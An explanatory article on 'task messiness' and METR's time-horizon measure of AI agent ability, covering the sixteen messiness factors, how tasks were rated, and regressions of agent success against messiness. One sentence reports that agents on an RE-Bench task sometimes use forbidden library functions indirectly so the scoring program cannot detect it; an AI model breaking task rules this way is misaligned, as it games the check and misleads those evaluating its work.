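# Task messiness and the performance of AI agents on realistic work

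## How agent performance is measured, and what the measurements leave out

Task messiness means the features of ordinary work that most tests leave out, such as goals that are not fully stated or surroundings that change during the work. The term is used mainly in research on AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal. Researchers have mostly tested agents on clean tasks, with a stated goal, a stable environment and an automatic score. How well the results carry over to messier work matters for judging what agents can do in a workplace now and for forecasting what they will do in a few years.

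Two tasks that each take a skilled person about an hour can differ in ways that might affect an agent's performance. The first example comes from a real test suite. The worker receives data in one format, along with example files, and must infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that converts the data to another format. A program marks the result. The second example is invented but typical of office work. A manager wants to know why two departments report different sales for the same month. One department is still correcting its figures, only one colleague knows what a certain spreadsheet column means, and an email to the wrong person could start a quarrel. The manager reads the explanation and decides whether it is good enough. An agent that completes the first task half the time might do much worse on the second, but a measure of difficulty based only on how long a person takes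 cannot distinguish between them.

### Human time as the measure of a task

The hour matters because the best-known measure of agent progress uses human time as its unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its researchers wanted a scale that could hold both very weak and very strong models, since any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three sets:

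- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They run from one minute of human work (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to 30 hours. The data-conversion task above, at 56 minutes, belongs to the same suite.
- RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. One asks for a faster version of a training script that behaves exactly as before.
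- A new set of 66 single-step questions, each taking between one second and 30 seconds, extended the scale downwards so that it could register early models such as GPT-2. One asks which of four files most likely contains a password.

To measure how long the tasks take, METR timed skilled people doing them. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and on HCAST, METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. In total, METR collected more than 800 of these human baselines, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed time of eight hours, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people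 who spent between seven and nine hours on the problem. METR estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baseline.

### The 50% time horizon

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating its successes to the human time of the tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the formula predicts a 50% chance of success.

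Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length faces a four-hour task. Four hours is two doublings above one hour, so the agent's chance of success is σ(0.6 × (−2)) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. On a fifteen-minute task, two doublings below the horizon, its chance is about 77%. A slope of 0.6 is realistic because it puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, at about twelve minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

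The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's page of current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

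Tasks that take people about the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent, but METR's formula treats them as equally difficult. The formula is adapted from item response theory, which is used in educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each question from people's answers. METR instead sets difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. If messiness makes a task harder for agents without slowing people down, the effect shows up only as agents doing worse on that task than the formula predicts.

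Difficulty rises less evenly with human completion time than METR's formula assumes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

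### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

A program scores every task in the suite, which restricts the form an answer can take and tends to exclude open-ended problems and those that call for a judgement about what is worth doing. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint about AI benchmarks in general in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that mechanical marking selects for clear-cut tasks. One of the original paper's main authors raised another problem in a later note for METR. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for answers that a program can check. Agents may therefore do better on automatically scored tasks, which resemble that training, than on comparable work that a program can't check.

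The tasks also require little context, meaning knowledge that an experienced employee has but the instructions leave out. Kwa and colleagues studied the effect of context using five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, splitting one issue in two. The repository's maintainers fixed the issues in the course of their work, and outside contractors then tried several of them, taking five to 18 times as long. One issue, which called for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models of the time failed at it in all 30 runs, which is surprising for a five-minute task but not for one that takes an hour and a half. Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the models' performance better than the maintainers' times did.

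The ratios are rough because contractors attempted only four of the issues, but they still affect how to interpret a horizon. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the ratios held more widely, a ten-hour horizon would correspond to between half an hour and two hours of an insider's work.

The environment in the suite's tasks seldom changes unless the agent changes it, whereas the departments in the sales example keep correcting their figures. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and few require the agent to ration a scarce resource. None involves another person or agent, so the agent never has to persuade, wait for or compete with anyone.

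METR built the tasks this way for practical reasons. Contractors and agents start from the same instructions to keep the comparison fair, since a task that depended on last month's meetings would mostly test who had attended them. Human attempts are also expensive. A long task takes a day of a professional's paid time, and a task that one slip can ruin produces more failed attempts for each usable one. Kwa and colleagues give the expense of these human baselines as part of the reason that so few of their tasks are unforgiving. The tasks also have to be repeatable, because METR now runs an agent six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all, and compares the results with those of models from earlier years. A program can mark every run to the same standard, but a live colleague or a changing website would make each run a slightly different task.

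The original paper lists most of these differences as limitations, and it rates its longer tasks on 16 messiness factors to see whether such differences affect the results.

### Where the measurements stand in late 2026

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The best agents' horizon had a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period.

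Progress since then has been faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time from 2023 onwards was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Estimates fell for some older models and rose for newer ones, mainly because the tasks were different. The new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error, but a modest change in the mix of tasks can shift the measured trend as well as individual scores, which matters when comparing clean and messy work.

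By then the suite was also running out of hard tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis began to matter too. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. In May it warned on its page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

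METR responded with a new set of measurements, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which credits them to the news site The Information.

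### A gap in level and a gap in trend

Agents could fall short on messy work in two ways, which can occur separately and have very different consequences. They could perform worse on messy tasks than on clean ones at a given date (a gap in level), or they could improve more slowly on messy tasks (a gap in trend).

In METR's comparison of different fields, horizons for operating a computer visually, by clicking through what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Both grew exponentially at a similar pace. If both keep doubling every 3.6 months, even a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of two years.

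If agents improved more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones, the gap would grow over time. For example, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months on clean tasks and every 7.2 months on messy ones, the ratio between them would grow about threefold each year and 32-fold in three years. Kwa and colleagues calculated how such differences affect forecasts, starting from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Agents would then reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. Halving the starting horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time instead would delay it by 4.8 years.

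The existing data also show how fast time horizons are growing more reliably than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the times recorded for humans. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis lacked the data to test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

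The stability of the trend on METR's own tasks does not carry over to messy work. A researcher can find a gap in performance between clean and messy tasks by testing one agent on tasks that differ in messiness. Finding a gap in how fast performance improves requires testing successive generations of agents on both kinds of task, and messy tasks cost the most to build and mark.

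## The sixteen messiness factors and how tasks were rated

METR's researchers based the messiness factors on what they saw in transcripts of failed runs. A transcript records each command an agent runs and the reasoning it writes, so a reader can often find where the run went wrong. Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which came out about a year later, and assigned each run one category of failure. GPT-4 most often repeated an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of its 31 failures but only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures were cases of giving up early, in which the agent dropped the task partway through or submitted an answer without checking it, often before it had looked at all the code or information it needed. The comparison is loose because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from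 harder ones.

Contractors also read every run on five groups of tasks where newer models had improved most, such as security puzzles and training machine learning models. They tried to explain the improvement and identify remaining weaknesses, two of which stood out.

Agents had trouble without feedback on whether they were right. With software tests or a script that checks the answer, an agent can try something, see it fail and try again. Without such checks, all the models that METR tested often had difficulty judging their own solutions. The tasks "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" were among the hardest for the models compared with other tasks of similar length. In both, the agent must guess a hidden function while using probes for information sparingly, so it cannot settle its doubts by endless trial and error.

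Agents also failed to look for readily available information. One task involved an unfamiliar programming interface, and agents were told in the instructions that a manual was available as a local file. They typically guessed the interface's commands first and opened the manual only after an error, even in runs that eventually succeeded. In a security puzzle, agents had to open a file whose text encoding they did not know. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's type.

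These are impressions from reading, with no count of how often each weakness caused a failure, and the models are now about two years old or older. Kwa and colleagues needed a rating for every task to find out whether messiness mattered across the whole suite.

### The factors

Each of the 16 factors had to be "representative" of the ways in which real work might be systematically harder than the suite's tasks, and "relevant" to how well agents perform. A rater decides which factors are present in a task, and the number present is the task's messiness score. The paper lists the factors without grouping them, but they fall roughly into eight subjects.

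| Subject | Factor | A task has the factor if |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone cannot settle the score, for example because the instructions contain a rule that the program does not check |
| | Implicit generalizability required | The agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless for the task's purpose, and the scoring checks for this |
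| | Non-explicit scoring description | The instructions leave out part of how the work is judged, and the gap creates real doubt about what to do |
| Feedback | No provided verification | The agent has no ready way to check its answer or score during the work, and checking takes real effort |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether an effect came from the agent's own actions or from something else |
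| Environment | Dynamic environment | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing, for a significant part of the task |
| Costly mistakes | Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out and is hard to replace, beyond the usual limits on time and computing cost |
| | Not easily resettable | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state, even if it has avoided obvious blunders |
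| | Irreversible mistakes | A weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance, in the first half of the work, of making a mistake that permanently lowers the achievable score |
| Other agents | Suboptimal behaviour exploited | The agent competes against other agents or programs that take advantage of weaknesses in its behaviour or output |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate live with other agents or services, or manage several live processes at once |
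| Information and novelty | Information seeking required | The agent must find out something that nobody would expect it to know beforehand, such as how a new system behaves |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty, and the task would be far easier or more routine without it |
| The agent itself | Self-modification required | The agent must change part of itself or the code through which it acts, build itself a new tool, or create data for such a purpose |
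| | Self-improvement required | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Origin | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or represents a complete piece of real work, and nobody has deliberately cut it down to something easier |

The paper illustrates several of the factors with examples. For implicit generalizability, an agent is asked to train a good small language model. It might reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce a single word fragment, which would satisfy the request as written but be too slow to use. For difficult counterfactuals, an agent is speeding up a network of computers that sometimes slows down for reasons not given in the instructions, so a slowdown that follows one of the agent's changes may have another cause. A task counts as real-time coordination if it requires several training runs in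 parallel, but not if the agent only has to watch one.

### Scoring one task

The invented sales question, in which a manager asks why two departments report different figures for the same month, can serve as a trial.

Eight of the factors are clearly present. The task is a complete piece of office work that nobody has simplified, and the manager judges the result herself. An explanation that blamed "timing differences" would answer her question, but she would notice that it was useless if it didn't tell her which figure to trust. She has not said whether she wants the main cause or a line-by-line reconciliation, which affects how the agent should spend its hour. The agent gets no feedback partway through on whether its explanation is correct. One department keeps correcting its figures while the agent works, only one colleague can explain a certain spreadsheet column, and the agent cannot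 take back an email it has sent.

The ratings for two more factors depend on the rater. If the agent allows for some duplicate entries and the difference between the departments shrinks, the department's own corrections might have had the same effect, so the task arguably involves difficult counterfactuals. For irreversible mistakes, the rater must imagine an analyst at the 20th percentile of people with the right background and estimate the chance that they would send a damaging email in the first half hour. One rater might say 10% and another 30%, and only the second would award the point.

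The other six factors are absent. Nobody is trying to exploit the agent's errors, email doesn't require live coordination, and reconciling two sets of figures is routine. The agent doesn't need to modify or improve itself, and the outcome doesn't depend on a scarce resource. (If the colleague were about to go on holiday and had time for only one message, the limited-resource factor would apply.) The sales question therefore scores between 8 and 10.

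### How METR's tasks scored

Two of METR's contractors and one researcher labelled the 104 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. They did not rate the 66 single-step questions. The mean score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

An ordinary hour of office work thus scores at least as high as the messiest task in the suite, and research lies outside the suite's range. METR's data can show how agents perform as the score rises from 0 to 8, so any claim about tasks that score 12 is an extrapolation. A commenter on *The length of horizons*, a LessWrong post critical of the time-horizon measure, raised a similar objection, calling the paper's messiness results very weak evidence about real work because the suite has no very messy tasks.

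Some of the factors, such as scarce resources and changing environments, hardly occur in the suite. Only a handful of tasks involve competition, including five in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary. A program scores every task, so the factor for scoring that is not purely automatic can apply only in unusual cases. One RE-Bench problem, for example, forbids certain functions of a machine learning library, and agents sometimes use them indirectly in ways the scoring program can't detect. Most of the average of 3.2 probably comes from a few of the remaining factors, such as missing checks and the need to seek information. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about the effect of rare factors such as a changing environment.

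Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, and the suite contains very few short, messy tasks. Some of the apparent effect of length on agents could therefore be an effect of messiness, and vice versa. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the same kind of problem in the larger suite of about 230 tasks. Those tasks still vary in topic and messiness, so the horizon estimates depend heavily on which types of task are common at each length. The note ranks the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistical method.

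### How much the score can tell

Adding up the labels gives every factor the same weight. A task scores 3 if an opponent exploits every weakness, the environment changes by the second and one early mistake ruins the attempt. A task also scores 3 if it comes from real life, provides no way to check the answer and requires the agent to look something up, though few people would call the two equally messy. In all, 560 combinations of the 16 factors produce a score of 3.

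The factors also overlap, so a single feature of a task can add several points. For example, a rule that the agent may query a hidden function only 20 times adds three points, because the queries are a limited resource, the task is hard to reset once they are spent, and wasting them early can permanently lower the achievable score. Self-improvement overlaps almost completely with self-modification, since an agent can hardly make itself better at a wide range of tasks without changing itself or creating the data to do so.

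Because the labels are yes or no, they hide differences of degree. A spreadsheet that a colleague updates every hour and a market that moves every second both count as dynamic environments. The labels also exaggerate small differences near a threshold. A 21% chance of an irreversible mistake earns a point and a 19% chance doesn't, although no rater could estimate the chance that finely. The definitions rely on words such as "significant", "saliently" and "non-trivial", which different people will read differently. The definition for scoring that is not purely automatic is confusing because it asks whether a program alone fails to settle the score, but two of the three conditions listed under it describe a task that a program does settle. In 2026, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to regrade the same tasks on about 25 mostly new factors and had similar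 problems with vague definitions and yes-or-no labels.

The messiness labels depended heavily on judgement, but Kwa and colleagues don't report how often the three raters agreed on them. They do report agreement for grades given to agents' and contractors' fixes to METR's own code. Grades from the code's maintainers correlated at between 88% and 91%, while those from outside contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%. Grading a fix is arguably more concrete than deciding whether a situation is novel. Two of the three messiness raters were also contractors, although they worked inside METR and may have known the tasks better than the graders knew the code.

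A simple calculation shows what unreliable labels would do. Suppose that raters get each label wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. A task that truly has T factors then receives an average score of

0.9T + 0.1(16 − T) = 1.6 + 0.8T

If, for illustration, each of the sixteen ratings had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a task with no factors would score 1.6 on average, and a task with eight would still average 8. The errors would shrink the average differences between tasks by a fifth. Each score would also vary at random by about 1.2 points, which is a lot in a suite where the mean is 3.2. Random errors of this kind would generally make messiness look less important than it is.

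People who agree on every definition might still disagree about what counts as messy. In a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the paper's authors, called subjectivity the biggest challenge for ratings of this kind. He described a colleague who would not rate any of METR's tasks as messy, because an algorithm scores them all and the instructions tell the agent what to do. Rein added that much of the difficulty in real work is figuring out what to do. On the colleague's view, tasks with messiness scores of 0 and 8 are all clean, so comparing them would reveal very little about messy work.

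### What the list leaves out

The list has no factor for an insider's context, although the contractors' slow progress on METR's repository issues suggests that it matters a great deal. A task that depends on years of experience with one codebase gets no point for that, though it might get one for information seeking. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, treats context, poor definition and messiness as three separate differences between benchmarks and real work. The original paper had counted under-specified goals among the messy details, so METR's use of "messiness" has shifted. The later note also points out that most projects lasting months require collaboration. The factor for real-time coordination covers live exchanges but not slower ones, such as waiting three days for a colleague's comments and then revising the plan.

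Another participant in the discussion of *The length of horizons* questioned whether the factors are representative, since real problems often require new ideas. The novel-situation factor comes closest to covering this, but it concerns an unusual constraint or property. A task with a strange constraint can still have an obvious solution, and an open problem in mathematics may require an idea that nobody has had even if it involves no unusual constraint.

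These gaps matter most when people use the score as a measure of realism. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Witkin equates the messiest half of METR's tasks with the most realistic half, and argues that agents' performance on that half should have been METR's headline result. According to METR's paper, the factors are meant to capture differences between the suite and hard real-world tasks, which gives this reading some support. But only one of the 16 factors, real-life source, directly concerns whether a task resembles real work. An artificial puzzle about a hidden function can get points for limited queries, irreversible mistakes, missing checks and information seeking, and score higher than a simple but genuine bug fix. A high score means only that a task has many features that researchers considered both common in real work and hard for agents, not that the task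 is realistic.

### Selection against the models of the day

Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly by considering what they thought affected the performance of the models available at the time. They expected every factor to make a task harder. The score is therefore likely to predict failure more strongly than a neutral measure of messiness would, at least for the models whose failures they had examined.

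The failed runs from GPT-4 and o1 show how quickly a list of messiness factors can become outdated. Repeating failed actions accounted for 39% of GPT-4's sampled failures and 6% of o1's. A researcher who wrote the list in late 2023 from GPT-4's transcripts would have noticed this problem above all, and might have included a factor for tasks that require recovery from many small errors. That factor would probably have predicted GPT-4's failures well and o1's much less well. The 2025 list could become outdated in the same way. If a newer agent opens the manual before it starts, a point for information seeking no longer indicates any particular difficulty.

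The factors cover only expected obstacles, so they can make real work look harder for agents than it is overall. Real work also has features that make it easier for agents than for people. For example, a lawyer might need two days to read 1,000 pages of contracts, which an agent can get through in minutes. No factor lowers a task's score for requiring a lot of reading or repeating the same step hundreds of times.

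The paper says that adjustments based on the score would probably work less well for models released long before or after its analysis. The best agents of late 2026 are more than a year and a half newer than any model in the paper, so using the 2025 ratings to mark down their time horizons would mean relying on weaknesses seen in much older systems. If the gap in agents' performance between high-scoring and low-scoring tasks shrinks from one generation to the next, the agents have become better at coping with the 16 factors, but they may still struggle with other features of messy work that the list omits.

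## How far messiness predicts failure once length is accounted for

Agents fail more often on METR's messier tasks, but those tasks also take people longer, and agents fail more often on long tasks in general. Kwa and colleagues accounted for length in their 2025 data and found that agents still failed a fair amount more often on messier tasks. A 2026 analysis of newer models, which used different factors, found almost no such pattern.

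### The 2025 regression

The regression starts from the success curve fitted for each agent, which turns a task's human time into a predicted chance of success. Kwa and colleagues subtracted this prediction from the share of runs that the agent passed, which gives the excess success rate. For example, if the curve predicts 60% and the agent passes three of its eight runs (37.5%), its excess success rate is −22.5 percentage points. They then plotted the excess success rate on each HCAST task against the task's messiness score and fitted a straight line:

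E = a + bM

E is the excess success rate, M is the messiness score, a is the height of the line at a score of zero, and b is its slope. The fitted slope is −0.081 and the R² is 0.251.

The slope means that when two tasks take people equally long, agents succeed about 8 percentage points less often on the one that scores a point higher for messiness. If agents do about as well as predicted at the mean score of 3.2, their success rate on the line is 26 points above the prediction at a score of 0 and 39 points below it at a score of 8.

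R² is the share of the variation in excess success rates that the line accounts for, here about a quarter. That corresponds to a correlation of −0.5, so agents do better on many messy tasks, and worse on many clean ones, than the tasks' length predicts.

Messiness explains about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained, and the size of that remainder depends on the range of tasks. In the paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in average success across the whole suite. But the suite runs from questions that take a few seconds, which almost every recent model answers correctly, to eight-hour research problems on which most models of the time scored close to zero. Length predicts success much less well within a narrower range. The LessWrong commenter chelsea 1 calculated an R² of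 0.48 for HCAST alone, and 0.41 without the tasks whose human times are estimates. Length therefore leaves about half of the variation on HCAST unexplained, and a quarter of that half is about 13% of the total. This figure is approximate because it combines R² values from two different kinds of fit.

The slope and R² are the same to three decimal places in both versions of the paper, although the later version adds results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The regression therefore probably covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

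### Difference or ratio

The paper defines the excess success rate in two ways. In the plot's caption, it is the difference between observed and predicted success, as above. In an appendix on how agents' results correlate, it is that difference divided by the predicted rate. The main text says only that each point of messiness reduces success by "roughly 8.1%", which could refer to either definition.

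The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the slope is read as a difference or a ratio. If agents do as well as predicted on one task, their success rate on a task four points messier would be 32.4 percentage points below the rate predicted for it under the first reading, and 32.4% below that rate under the second.

| Success predicted from length | Four points messier, as a difference | Four points messier, as a ratio |
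|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 61% |
| 60% | 28% | 41% |
| 30% | −2% | 20% |

The two readings nearly agree for tasks that an agent should find easy and diverge for harder ones, until the difference gives an impossible negative success rate. For an agent whose slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the first reading's drop from 60% to 28% success matches the effect of making a task about five times longer, and the second's drop from 60% to 41% matches that of making it about two and a half times longer. At the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper, four points of messiness would put agents about 16 months behind on the first reading and nine months behind on the second.

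The difference is probably the intended meaning, because it is the definition given with the plot and ratios can become very large when the predicted rate is small. If an agent passes one run in eight on a task with a predicted rate of 1%, the difference is 11.5 percentage points, which is 1,150% of the predicted rate. If the regression used ratios, a few lucky runs on long tasks would dominate it.

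### Scores above 8

Kwa and colleagues describe the straight line as an approximation that gives a rough sense of the effect's size. It breaks down for much messier work, such as writing a research paper. At a messiness score of 12, the line lowers the predicted success rate by 71 percentage points, so a 60% rate predicted from length alone would become −11%. At 15, it lowers the rate by 96 points, so even an agent certain to succeed based on length alone would succeed only 4% of the time, no matter how long its time horizon.

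A more plausible formula puts messiness inside the logistic function:

p = σ(β(log h − log t) − γ(M − 3.2))

The new term γ sets how much each point of messiness lowers the odds of success. A value of 0.33 gives the same drop of about 8 percentage points when the chance of success is near 50%. For a task with a predicted success rate of 60%, the curve and the straight line agree to within about five percentage points at every messiness score from 0 to 8. They differ greatly beyond that range. For a task with a score of 12 and a predicted success rate of 95%, the line gives 24% and the curve 51%.

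METR's tasks cannot show which is closer to the truth, since none of them scores above 8.

### Whether messiness is the cause

Agents tend to underperform on the same tasks, which suggests that something besides length matters. Kwa and colleagues compared success rates task by task for each pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.71. Much of that comes from length, since all the models do better on short tasks. The average correlation was still 0.38 for excess success rates, which adjust for length.

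Messiness might explain some of this shared pattern, but so might errors in the human times. If the people timed on a task were unusually quick, its recorded time is too short, and every agent will seem to underperform on it. METR estimated in its March 2026 note that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For times that METR's researchers estimated rather than measured, the factor is four.

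Errors in recorded task times can make messiness look more harmful than it is. Of the tasks recorded as taking one hour, some really take half an hour and others two hours. Because messy tasks tend to be longer, the messier ones in this group are more likely to be the two-hour tasks. Agents would do worse on them for that reason alone, and the regression would attribute the difference to messiness.

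Timing only successful human attempts probably adds to the problem. Kwa and colleagues warn that this makes the recorded times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. A task that one mistake can ruin presumably has more failed attempts than a forgiving task, so its recorded time may be less accurate.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because Kwa and colleagues fitted the length curves first, without messiness. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so those curves already include some of the effect of messiness, and the second step underestimates it. In a simple linear version of the calculation, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of human time. If r were 0.5, a true slope of −0.108 would be estimated as −0.081.

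The shortage of short, messy tasks also limits the regression. Most tasks with high messiness scores are long, and the agents of early 2025 usually failed long tasks anyway. An agent with a predicted success rate of 5% can fall short of that prediction by at most 5 percentage points, so the regression may understate the effect of messiness on long tasks. It also provides very little evidence about how messiness affects a ten-minute task.

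The slope is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the sample is small. The R² and the 97 tasks imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to −0.11. But the tasks belong to only 46 families of similar problems, and treating each family as one observation widens the interval to about −0.04 to −0.12. Repeating the runs would add little information. In the larger 2026 dataset, Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

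The interval covers only sampling error. It does not account for errors in the human times, or for the fact that Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly with these models' failures in mind.

### When the length curve is wrong

Every excess success rate depends on the curve that supplies the prediction. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which can bend but never falls and is the same for all agents:

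log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Here α is the agent's ability. A second version also lets each task's difficulty differ from the value of f for its length, by an amount that depends on the task and its family. The researchers tested both versions on task families left out of the fitting. Both predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though some of the improvements were within the margin of error.

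The bend in f matters most between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Suppose an agent with an eight-minute horizon succeeds half the time throughout this range. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, METR's formula predicts 77% success on two-minute tasks and 24% on 30-minute tasks. The agent's excess success rate would be −27 points on the short tasks and +26 on the long ones, even if all the tasks were equally messy. Each error is larger than the difference METR's messiness slope predicts for three points of messiness.

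The example exaggerates the problem, because the real curve still rises slightly. A wrong curve can also hide an effect as well as create one. If the 30-minute tasks are messier than the two-minute ones, agents' unexpectedly good results on them would hide some of the harm done by messiness. Finding out how the errors balance over the whole suite would require repeating the regression with the flexible curve.

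One possible cause of the flat stretch is the way METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two such tasks may therefore differ in length without differing much in difficulty.

A straight line can still work well over the full range of lengths. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also estimates task difficulty from models' results, fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. It then uses that line to estimate human times for other benchmarks. Fithian and Nguyen's ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The straight line's errors are concentrated in agents with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4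 era, which contributed much of the 2025 data. For the strongest agents, the straight line and the flexible curve nearly coincide.

The newest agents' curves are also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if it had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. According to METR's formula, its predicted success would rise from about 74% to just over 80% on a two-hour task and fall from 50% to about 43% on a 12-hour task. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore shift the excess success rate on a long, messy task by nearly as much as a one-point change in messiness does.

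Fithian and Nguyen's second version could provide a better test. The gap between a task's estimated difficulty and the value of f for its length measures how much harder the task is than its length implies. Unlike a success rate, this gap has no floor at zero. Their model includes human time and task family but not messiness. In its March note, METR described allowing messier tasks to be harder as a reasonable change, but did not try it.

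### Regrading the tasks with GPT-5.4

In the 2026 analysis, the researcher tried to explain why agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. The researcher put GPT-5.4 in the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the tools an agent would have, and told it to grade the task instead of solving it. The model rated each task on about 25 yes-or-no factors, including whether an agent could check its score easily, whether mistakes were easy to undo, whether the task resembled AI training data, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it. Some factors combined several others, and one of these was based on AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's account of where agents are strongest.

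The researcher then measured how far four models' success rates differed from what METR's curves predicted, and averaged the results for each task. Two of the models were versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. All four are newer than any model in the 2025 regression. Three metrics compared each factor with these averages:

- the correlation between the factor and the difference from predicted success
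- the average gap between tasks with the factor and tasks without it
- how well the factor predicted whether the models did better or worse than expected, leaving out tasks where they did about as expected

The researcher refined the factors and metrics on a small subset of tasks and named the most promising factors before analysing the full set, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Testing many factors will produce some apparent effects by chance, so the researcher also applied a Bonferroni adjustment, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

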